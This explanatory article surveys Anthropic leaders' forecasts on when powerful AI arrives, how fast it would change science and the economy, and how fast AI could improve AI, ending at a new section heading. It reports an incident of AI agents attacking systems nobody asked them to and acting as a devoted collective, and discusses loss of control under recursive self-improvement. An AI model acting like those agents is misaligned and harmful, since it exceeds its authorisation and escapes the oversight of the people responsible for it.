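# Anthropic leaders' views on how quickly powerful AI would compound

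## What do Anthropic's leaders mean by powerful AI, and when did they expect it?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, started in 2021 as an AI safety and research company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began his career as a biologist and worked at the AI company OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Other co-founders include Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Jack Clark, who came to AI policy from technology journalism. Since 2023 the company's leaders have argued in public that AI will soon outdo the best human experts and then speed up its own development and much else. They see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders do not, and the company's investors are betting on something like this being true.

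Anthropic's leaders forecast both how fast AI will improve AI and how fast it will change everything else, such as medicine, employment and economic growth. AI improves AI when models write code, run experiments and help train their successors, so each generation arrives sooner than it otherwise would. The two speeds are easy to confuse, but they can differ because AI research happens largely on computers, while a new drug has to be tested in cells, animals and patients.

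In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI would probably help build still more powerful AI. But he expected this to matter less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually set the pace of science outside AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) likewise gave separate timelines for AI's capabilities and its effects. It said AI might be more capable than everyone within one to two years, yet take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

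### The argument of 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is the company's fullest early case for rapid progress. Its argument begins with an observation from the mid-2010s, when some of the company's future staff noticed that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. They graphed the computation going into the largest models and found that it was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every three to four months. That is about seven times faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

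The argument that extra computation matters relies on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how AI models improve predictably with more computation, data and size. A scaling law is usually a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in training computation, for example, cuts the model's error in predicting text by about the same percentage. Several future founders of Anthropic worked out these laws in 2019 and used them to help justify the expense of GPT-3, the large language model whose training they led at OpenAI.

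In 2019 the same people thought five other things might be "walls" that stalled progress: multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer of learning between tasks, and long-term memory. By 2023, according to the essay, several had fallen, including multimodality and logical reasoning. Most of the staff expected progress to continue for this reason. Money was no obvious limit either, since training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider.

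The last step concerns compounding. The essay argues that feedback loops from using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". It gives two small examples: code-writing models were making researchers more productive, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles, was reducing the need for human feedback.

Anthropic's forecast rested partly on measurement and partly on judgment, as a long footnote explains. Computation grew about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the company guessed that it grew another 50-fold between GPT-3 and the best models of 2023. It expected roughly 1,000-fold growth over the next five years, which is only about fourfold a year, so the forecast did not need the tenfold trend to hold. Many at Anthropic felt that a jump of that size could bring human-level performance on most tasks. That was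 a judgment, because a scaling law predicts how much error a model will make, but people still have to guess what a model with that error will be able to do. According to the footnote, most of the company's internal disagreement was about that guess.

Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%, and conceded that the whole picture "may be completely wrongheaded". Its staff tended to think the picture was more likely right than wrong, but acknowledged that working on AI might have biased them. These statements are compatible because the 10% was a minimum that the company thought anyone could infer from public facts, while "more likely than not" described what its staff believed about rapid progress in general.

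Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave the United States Senate a slightly different breakdown that July, multiplying three trends: the number of chips used to train a model (growing two- to fivefold a year), the speed of each chip (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling every year). Together, his ranges give a gain of about sixfold to twentyfold a year. Extrapolating, he said that within two to three years AI might facilitate "extraordinary insights" across many fields of science and engineering. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, repeated the tenfold figure to another Senate gathering in December. He kept the longer horizon for an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, which he expected "perhaps in the coming decade".

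### What counts as powerful AI

Phrases like "human-level" leave a good deal of room for argument about whether a forecast has come true. Amodei narrowed the room in 2024. He disliked the common term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he found imprecise and loaded with hype, and wrote instead of "powerful AI", a model or group of models with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
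- It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It can direct experiments, order materials or give people instructions, and does all of this better than the most capable humans in the world.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
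- It has no body, but can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces on one, as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarized powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition doesn't require AI to be improving AI, or to have changed the economy yet. He counted the five to ten years of his "compressed 21st century" in biology and medicine from the point when AI meets this definition.

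Some of the properties are much harder to meet than others. Models already met the speed requirement in 2024, when, according to a footnote, they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. The number of copies depends on how many chips a company owns, and Amodei matched it to the size of computer clusters projected for about 2027. That date is slightly at odds with his view, a few lines earlier, that powerful AI might arrive in 2026.

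### The forecasts

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though there were also ways it could take much longer. He then set timing aside, since the essay was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

Five months later, on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave a firmer date in its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. The submission says that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic's web page announcing the submission instead says "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

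Those sentences make substantially different claims. "Could emerge as soon as" gives an earliest date, so a later arrival cannot prove it wrong. "We expect" gives a central forecast, and the announcement also narrows the window from the whole of 2027 to its first months. The announcement attributes the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which contains no such expectation. Someone who read only the announcement would think that Amodei had predicted a date, when he had named the earliest one he thought plausible.

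The submission is less cautious in its introduction, which states without qualification that powerful AI will arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Its definition of powerful AI is also less demanding than the essay's. It requires intellect "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel Prize winners, whereas the essay required intellect exceeding theirs, and it omits the essay's millions of copies and their speed.

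Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, discussed the discrepancy in November 2025. He thought "we expect" sounded like a probability above 50%, and "could" like something nearer 25%. He expected the prediction to have clearly failed by the middle of 2027. He still expected that by early 2027 AI systems might double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day, but he thought this fell well short of a country of geniuses.

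By January 2026 Amodei was writing that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though it might also be considerably further out. He saw a decent chance of it arriving within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. Fortune (2026) kept the hedge, reporting that such systems "may materialize" in that time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dropped it, attributing to Amodei a strong belief that "we will face" them within a year or two.

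Amodei next restated his forecast in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he judged powerful AI likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". "As early as 2026" had become early 2027 at the soonest in the January essay, and the June wording points to somewhere between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Over twenty months, his earliest date moved back by about a year, while his confidence rose from "could" to "likely". It is reasonable to revise a forecast this way as evidence comes in, but he has put powerful AI one to two years away for most of two years.

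### Against AI as it stands in December 2026

On pure intelligence, mathematics is the clearest case. In November, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, reported, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. This meets the "unsolved theorems" test about as fully as anything could. (It also came a few months after the end of the window for "extraordinary insights" that Amodei had given the Senate.)

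Programming is close behind. In June Amodei wrote that AI was producing most of the code at the major AI companies. But he had warned in January that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing, managing computing resources and revising the product. The definition requires Nobel-level ability across *most* relevant fields, and success in mathematics and code does not show that AI has this ability in biology or novel writing. AI partly meets this requirement, but how far is open to dispute.

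Models have the interfaces Amodei describes, since they can browse, write and run programs, and act on the internet. But his definition also requires more skill than the best humans have at everything a remote worker might do, including directing experiments and managing people. That is a very high standard, and ability in mathematics is little evidence that models meet it. The requirement for physical equipment is easier to meet, at least as written. Amodei asks only that a model *can* control robots and instruments through a computer, without specifying how well, and a model that writes and runs code can do this in a basic way.

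Models' ability to work autonomously has improved quickly. In January Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an independent non-profit that measures what AI models can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability. Newer models have gone well past that. Whether they can handle tasks lasting weeks is a separate question, and the wording is ambiguous because "weeks" could refer to the human's working time or the model's. If the model itself is to work for a week at ten times human speed, the task amounts to ten weeks of human labour. Reliability matters too, since a 50% failure rate would be unacceptable in an employee.

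*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes a 2026 incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents behaved as a single devoted collective. The agents attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. So copies can cooperate, but these agents did not show the autonomy of a smart employee who asks for clarification. Amodei tied the millions of copies to the clusters of about 2027, so on his schedule they are not yet due.

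Amodei does not appear to have said that powerful AI has arrived. In June he placed it in the future, and in September he wrote of gaining time "before models reach critical levels of capability". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which suggests a process still under way.

The announcement's window of late 2026 or early 2027 therefore has a few months left, and Amodei's June estimate fell outside it. In a September essay, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. This could bring the date forward. But in the same essay he called on the industry to slow down, and suggested that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. If companies and governments take that advice, a late arrival will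 not be good evidence that the forecast was wrong.

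## Once powerful AI exists, how fast would it change science and the economy?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei supposes that powerful AI already exists and asks what the next five to ten years would look like. He rejects two extreme answers. The first is that the world would change within seconds or days, as AI builds on itself and solves every scientific and engineering problem almost at once. He thinks this ignores how long it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The second is that a lack of data or society's resistance already limits the pace of progress, so more intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could direct work in the real world.

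### Marginal returns to intelligence

To find a pace between these extremes, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same, and it depends on what else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask the same thing about intelligence: how much faster does a task go if whoever is doing it is smarter, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful? He lists five things:

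- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so an experiment on them takes a certain time however clever the experimenter. Many experiments also have to follow one another, because each builds on the last.
- Data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
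- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring a million times more precisely buys only about twenty more days of forecast.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments hold back many things that work technically. Amodei's examples include clinical trials, nuclear power and even elevators.
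- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Given time, intelligence can get around most of these limits. Smarter biologists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. They might also improve the clinical trial system or make human trials less necessary. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less over time, although physical laws will remain a constraint.

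None of this is enough to predict how fast science and the economy would change. That also requires estimating, for each field, how much of the current delay comes from thinking and how much from waiting.

### The estimate for biology

Amodei's most detailed estimate is for biology and medicine. He imagines a virtual biologist that does the whole job, including inventing methods, designing experiments, and directing laboratory robots or people as a professor directs graduate students. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he is describing AI as a tool for analysing data.

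Amodei claims that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely. They include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes; genome sequencing; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack cancer. He guesses that such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers.

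He bases this on several observations. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Successful projects often began as afterthoughts with little funding, so money was not the main constraint. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. Some could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it.

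This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. Scientists who make one great discovery attract money and good students, which help them make the next. The CRISPR story also partly supports the other side, because part of the 25 years was a wait for data, one of Amodei's own limiting factors. Researchers noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but they didn't report until 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, because they needed viral genomes for comparison.

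Ten times the normal rate for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". But the big discoveries drive over half of progress, not all of it. If they account for exactly half and the rest continues at today's pace, a tenfold rise in discoveries speeds up biology only five and a half times, and ten years yield 55 years of progress. For a full tenfold speedup, the rest of biology has to speed up too. Amodei assumes it will, because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries.

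Clinical trials often take years, but Amodei thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. An average cancer drug extends life by a few months, which takes a huge trial to measure reliably. Drugs that work very well get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have taken about two. If each drug takes roughly a year, and researchers need only a few tries at each problem while working on many problems at once, five to ten years is enough for the progress he predicts.

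Anti-ageing drugs are harder, because their effects take decades to appear. Amodei predicts a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150, but concedes that people might achieve this within the period without yet knowing it.

Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and Amodei infers that human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, death rates would fall by about 87% in 100 years. The reduction of 95% or more that he considers possible would take about 150 years, so by this rough calculation his forecast for cancer requires somewhat more than one compressed century.

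### A thousand years in ten, but not a hundred in one

Amodei is open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, though he admits that this may sound absurd. Yet he is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. These views seem inconsistent at first, because 1,000 years of progress in ten years averages 100 years of progress per year.

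He answers that there is an unavoidable constant delay, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat and refine them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. But many experiments can run at once. If a hundred laboratories each start a six-month experiment, they have no results after five months and a hundred results after six.

A simple formula shows how this resolves the puzzle. It is an illustration, and Amodei does not use it:

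progress = rate × (time − delay), with no progress until the delay is over.

Suppose every discovery needs four rounds of six-month experiments, so the first results take two years to arrive. Suppose also that progress then comes at a rate of 170 years per year. The total would be zero after one year, 170 years of progress after three, 510 after five, and 1,020 after eight.

However, the formula gives an optimistic estimate because it counts the delay only once. When one discovery depends on another, their delays add up. A chain of five discoveries with a two-year delay each takes ten years, no matter how many copies of the AI work on it. Amodei says that many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of each other. This is more plausible for the next 100 years of biology than for the next 1,000, since later discoveries tend to rely on earlier ones. Gene editing, for example,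 would have been of little use before anyone could sequence a gene.

### From medicine to economies

Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about inventing new technology, because economies are intrinsically complex and involve many more human constraints. Corrupt or weak institutions can make a good plan fail, and people may refuse treatments that work. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He is even less sure about his ideas for improving government, which he says may be unrealistically utopian.

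Amodei suggests that the developing world could grow by 20% a year, though he calls this a "dream scenario" that would not happen by default. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions, like those of the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. The other half would come from new technology spreading by itself. Amodei says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person, 20% annual growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so the claim holds only at the ten-year end of his range, and only if the 20% is growth per person.

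Early in 2026, Amodei applied a similar figure to the whole economy. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how AI companies would make money. Amodei answered that the economy may grow by 10–20% a year, and said he had written this in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay has no such forecast for the whole economy, only the dream scenario for poor countries. He also worried that growth might reach 50% in Silicon Valley and places with social ties to it, but barely change elsewhere.

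### Would superintelligence go faster?

Some critics think Amodei's estimates are far too low because he underrates what intelligence well above the human level could do. They say he describes AI reaching the level of the best humans and then staying near it for five to ten years, without explaining why it would stop there. Amodei does expect AI to keep improving, but with limited effect. The critics point out that people differ enormously in ability even though every brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests to them that the returns to intelligence continue far beyond the smartest person.

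They also doubt that experiments limit progress as much as Amodei thinks. They mostly accept that no one could work out biology from the laws of physics alone, since one cannot tell from those laws which creatures exist. But a superintelligence might learn much more from existing data and need far fewer experiments than humans do. In the formula above, if it needed one round of experiments instead of four, the delay would fall from two years to six months.

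In 2026, Amodei told Ross Douthat, a columnist at *The New York Times*, "You don't have to have the full Machine God". He doubted that such a system would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems like those in biology. He said greater intelligence keeps helping in chess or Go up to an extremely high level, but the real world has many more limits, because at some point people have to try things and then get medicines through the regulatory system. He called this "diminishing returns to intelligence", meaning that each gain in intelligence helps less than the one before.

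Amodei told Douthat that an AI that did not have to care about humans could perhaps go off to Mars and build its own society of automated factories. But Amodei wants to improve human society, and he thinks there is a maximum rate at which anyone can do that humanely. His essay contains the same idea, since it includes constraints from humans on the assumption that AI is *aligned*, meaning that it would not want to break laws or harm people. Part of his speed limit is therefore a choice, so someone could agree with him about medicine in a well-run world and still expect an AI that ignored human wishes to change things much faster.

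The factual part of the dispute is how many experiments a much smarter scientist would need, which nobody has measured. Amodei concedes some of the critics' point in a footnote, where he says AI could choose experiments better and learn more from each round. The critics have no estimate of how far the number of experiments could fall.

### Would people adopt it that quickly?

Other critics think change will come far more slowly than Amodei expects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factory owners gained little from electric power for decades, until they redesigned their buildings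 and reorganized the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

Amodei agrees that adoption takes time, but disagrees about how much. He told Patel to expect something "extremely fast, but not instant", with one exponential curve for what the models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An individual developer can start using it at once. A large company has to involve its lawyers, check security, justify the cost to its managers and introduce the tool to perhaps 3,000 developers, so it adopts it many months after a start-up does. Even so, he said, large companies were adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

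Patel suggested that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the models can't do the job. He argued that employers hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky, and that an AI should be easier to bring in because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes and its copies can share what they learn. Amodei replied that both explanations were true, because AI was not yet a country of geniuses and would still take time to adopt once it was.

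Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue as evidence of speed. It grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. This shows that customers will buy AI quickly, but it is weaker evidence that AI is changing their work, and $10 billion is only about 0.01% of the world economy. Amodei also said that growth could not continue at that rate forever.

Amodei thought that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow powerful AI after one or two years, and at the very most five. He found it hard to imagine the industry not reaching trillions before 2030. But companies must order computing capacity a year or two ahead, and he said that if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion worth a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He was therefore buying much less capacity than his most optimistic forecast would justify, mainly because he was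 unsure how fast customers would adopt the technology.

Medicine is even harder, because after discovering a drug people have to manufacture it, get it approved and distribute it. Amodei noted that the COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio, which he considers the most difficult case, still survives in remote places after some 50 years of vaccination. He also argued in the 2024 essay that medicine has an unusually good record of adoption once a drug exists, whereas nuclear power, for example, depends on collective political decisions.

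### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Nobody can test the five-to-ten-year estimate yet, because the period begins only when powerful AI arrives. But if Amodei is right about the limiting factors behind that estimate, AI should speed up a field that needs little besides thinking sooner than one that has to wait for cells to grow, and people can already check whether it does.

Mathematics needs no laboratory or regulator's permission, and most of its data is in published papers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a writer who goes by djbinder recalls that only a few years ago people were mocking AI models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Then, within a few months in 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily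 on them solved a long series of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder considers this unprecedented in the history of science.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October release by OpenAI that covered 372 open problems. OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of them and proved special cases of another 27%. The work was also cheap, taking about three hours of ordinary computing time per problem, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI had given the model some 4,000 problems, and more than nine in ten did not make it into the release, so intelligence is still scarce even in mathematics.

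Solving a mathematical problem also doesn't immediately change anything outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in all sorts of ways, some practical, and he cited this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work.

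Biology has a much more modest example. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduces a research group that the company formed that spring to see whether AI could speed up the kind of discovery described in Amodei's essay. Tasneem Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 DNA sequences and that researchers then confirmed the finding in the laboratory. Anthropic says its own scientists gave only high-level direction. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent noticed the repeats by eye. When the company announced the finding in September, nobody knew what the enzymes did, much as biologists in 1987 had seen CRISPR's repeats but did not know what they were for.

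The contrast between the two fields fits Amodei's framework. Progress was very fast where thinking was the main limit, and slower where someone had to do experiments. But this is an inference from one large body of results and a single enzyme, and another possible explanation is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a proof step by step, as it has for 42% of OpenAI's results, and developers can use such checks to train better models. Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental doubt about AI concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as discovering something like CRISPR. So AI may be ahead in mathematics partly because it is better at mathematics, and not only because biology experiments take time.

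Laboratory results could eventually show which of the two explanations is right. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI should produce more good ideas than biologists have time to test, and a large share of the ideas they test should work. If AI is weaker at biology, most of its ideas will fail.

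## How fast do they expect AI to improve AI?

Most of the delays that Amodei expects in medicine don't apply to AI research. Researchers can test a new training method on computers they already have, although the scarcity of those computers still limits them. Even so, AI could improve itself much faster than it advances biology, and Amodei allowed for this possibility from the start.

### From a footnote to a forecast

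In the tenth footnote of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would help build better AI and that AI would keep getting smarter quickly. He played down the effect this would have on other sciences, partly because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

His doubts were about the rest of science, where a six-month experiment on mice takes six months even if a model doubles in ability every month. They weren't a prediction that self-improvement will be slow. The footnote gives no rate of self-improvement beyond the word "quickly". It also doesn't apply his list of limiting factors to AI research, although in the main text he mentions the time it takes to build hardware.

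Kaplan was more specific in December 2025, when he told the *Guardian* that between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He described an AI about as smart as its makers building a much smarter AI, then getting that AI's help to build an even smarter one. He said nobody knows where the process would end. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when it needs no human work. Kaplan thought it could set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability, and that this might be hugely beneficial.

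Kaplan saw two main risks. Once no human was involved, people might lose control of the systems or not know what the systems were doing. Someone might also use them to seize power. In Futurism's *Risky Business*, a report on the interview, he calls letting AI train AI "an extremely high-stakes decision". His dates are for that decision. They suggest when he thought AI would be able to train its successor, but people could still choose not to let it.

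A month later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which was substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. He described this feedback loop as "gathering steam month by month", and thought that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation.

In the 2024 footnote, powerful AI arrives first and then helps build something better. By January 2026, Amodei counted the loop of AI improving AI among his reasons for expecting powerful AI soon, because he thought that extending past trends would probably underestimate the rate of progress.

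### Clark's odds

In *Import AI 455*, a May issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his estimate for 2027 as 30%. He did not expect it in 2026, though he thought a model well behind the best might train its successor within a year or two. He told Axios that the trend would "if anything" speed up.

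In January, Amodei wrote that the loop "may be" one to two years away, a range that ends in early 2028. Clark's odds for about that time were closer to one in three, which makes Amodei's forecast look more like an early date than a central estimate. The two don't contradict each other, because Amodei said only that the loop might be that close.

Clark based his estimate mostly on public tests of the skills that AI research requires. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In PostTrainBench, a model must further train a small language model to improve its performance on tasks like mathematics and programming. The best AI systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human researchers had made.

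Those scores don't show whether AI can come up with new ideas. Clark argued that it may not need to. Inventions like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. He concluded that even an uncreative AI could push the field forward, though more slowly than a creative one.

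He was unsure about creativity itself. His best evidence came from mathematicians who tried a Google model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. The wave of mathematical results later in 2026 makes this part of his case much stronger, but it doesn't settle the matter for AI research, where testing an idea can take an expensive training run and the result is often harder to interpret than a proof.

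### Three futures

In June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro set out three possible futures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

In the first, progress stalls, either because the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, or because chips and electricity run short. The curves might flatten because the judgment of a great researcher can't come from more computation and data. Favaro and Clark include this future "for completeness" but consider it unlikely, because every ability they can measure has followed the same curve so far without flattening. That is reasonable evidence about the next few months, but an S-curve also looks exponential until it starts to flatten.

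In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while humans choose the directions and judge the results. Efficiency gains compound, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark think we are probably heading toward this future. They argue that it doesn't require AI to develop good research judgment, because people who spend nearly all their time setting direction can guide far more work than before.

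The third is full recursive self-improvement, which they call plausible. Humans would mostly oversee and check the work, and the speed of progress would depend on how much computation is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. They are least certain here about whether AI would stay aligned. Models might solve alignment themselves, or small faults might build up as each generation trains the next.

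Clark had illustrated the second possibility with arithmetic. If a method for aligning AI is 99.9% accurate and the errors multiply, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects any errors, which is more realistic when generations come faster, because people have less time to find mistakes.

Even in the third future, Favaro and Clark expect daily life to change only as fast as its own bottlenecks allow. For example, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Amodei drew the same distinction in his footnote.

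### Amdahl's law

The difference between the second and third futures is easier to see with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Favaro and Clark apply to organizations. It gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If 90% of the work runs 50 times faster, the whole runs only about 8.5 times faster. The whole can never run more than 10 times faster, however much that 90% speeds up, because the other 10% takes as long as before.

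Claude already produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become a bottleneck. As an invented example, suppose engineers once spent 60% of their time writing code, 20% reviewing it and 20% on everything else. If writing becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 2.2 times faster, and review rises from 20% of the time to about 43%. If review also becomes ten times faster, the total speed-up is about 3.6 times. Anthropic has started to speed up review by having Claude check every proposed change, but people then have to decide how far to trust those checks.

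The last few percent of *p* matter a great deal, because raising it from 90% to 99% lifts the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. In the second future, humans still set the direction, which keeps *p* below 100% and limits the total speed-up. In the third, *p* reaches 100% as far as human labour is concerned, so that limit disappears. Computation still limits *s*, since an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week needs them whether a person or an AI designed it.

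But Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up. If AI made research 8.5 times faster and the speed-up never grew, progress would be quick but steady. An intelligence explosion requires each generation of AI to speed up work on the next by more than the previous one did.

### A speed limit

By September, Amodei thought AI was improving AI fast enough that the process needed to be slowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that the drastic acceleration he had seen since the summer could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said pacing did not mean halting training.

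In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from models that help write data filters to models that build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He thought AI might soon be capable of the latter, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. He proposed that companies be legally required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

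Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. Michael Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary of the plan, that the company can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments and does not make them permanent. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei defends the short wait by saying that it at least stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

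Over six generations of models, a wait of 14 days per generation adds up to 84 days, or less than three months. A 60-day wait adds up to 360 days, and a 90-day wait to 540 days, or about a year and a half.

A fixed wait matters more as generations get shorter. Suppose the first generation takes 180 days to build and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The sixth takes 59 days, so a 14-day wait adds about a quarter to it. The twentieth would take under three days, and the same wait would make it more than six times as long. Without any wait, any number of generations would fit within 900 days of the start. This is the purest mathematical form of an intelligence explosion, and a fixed wait rules it out if each model has to help build the next.

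That proviso matters because researchers can keep using the previous model while the new one waits. Gould and Bostock (2026) allowed for this when they simulated AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay ASI (artificial superintelligence) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Simple addition suggests that Amodei's proposed law might delay ASI by roughly a year over six generations, but in the simulation the delay is far shorter than the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

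### Too little, or self-serving?

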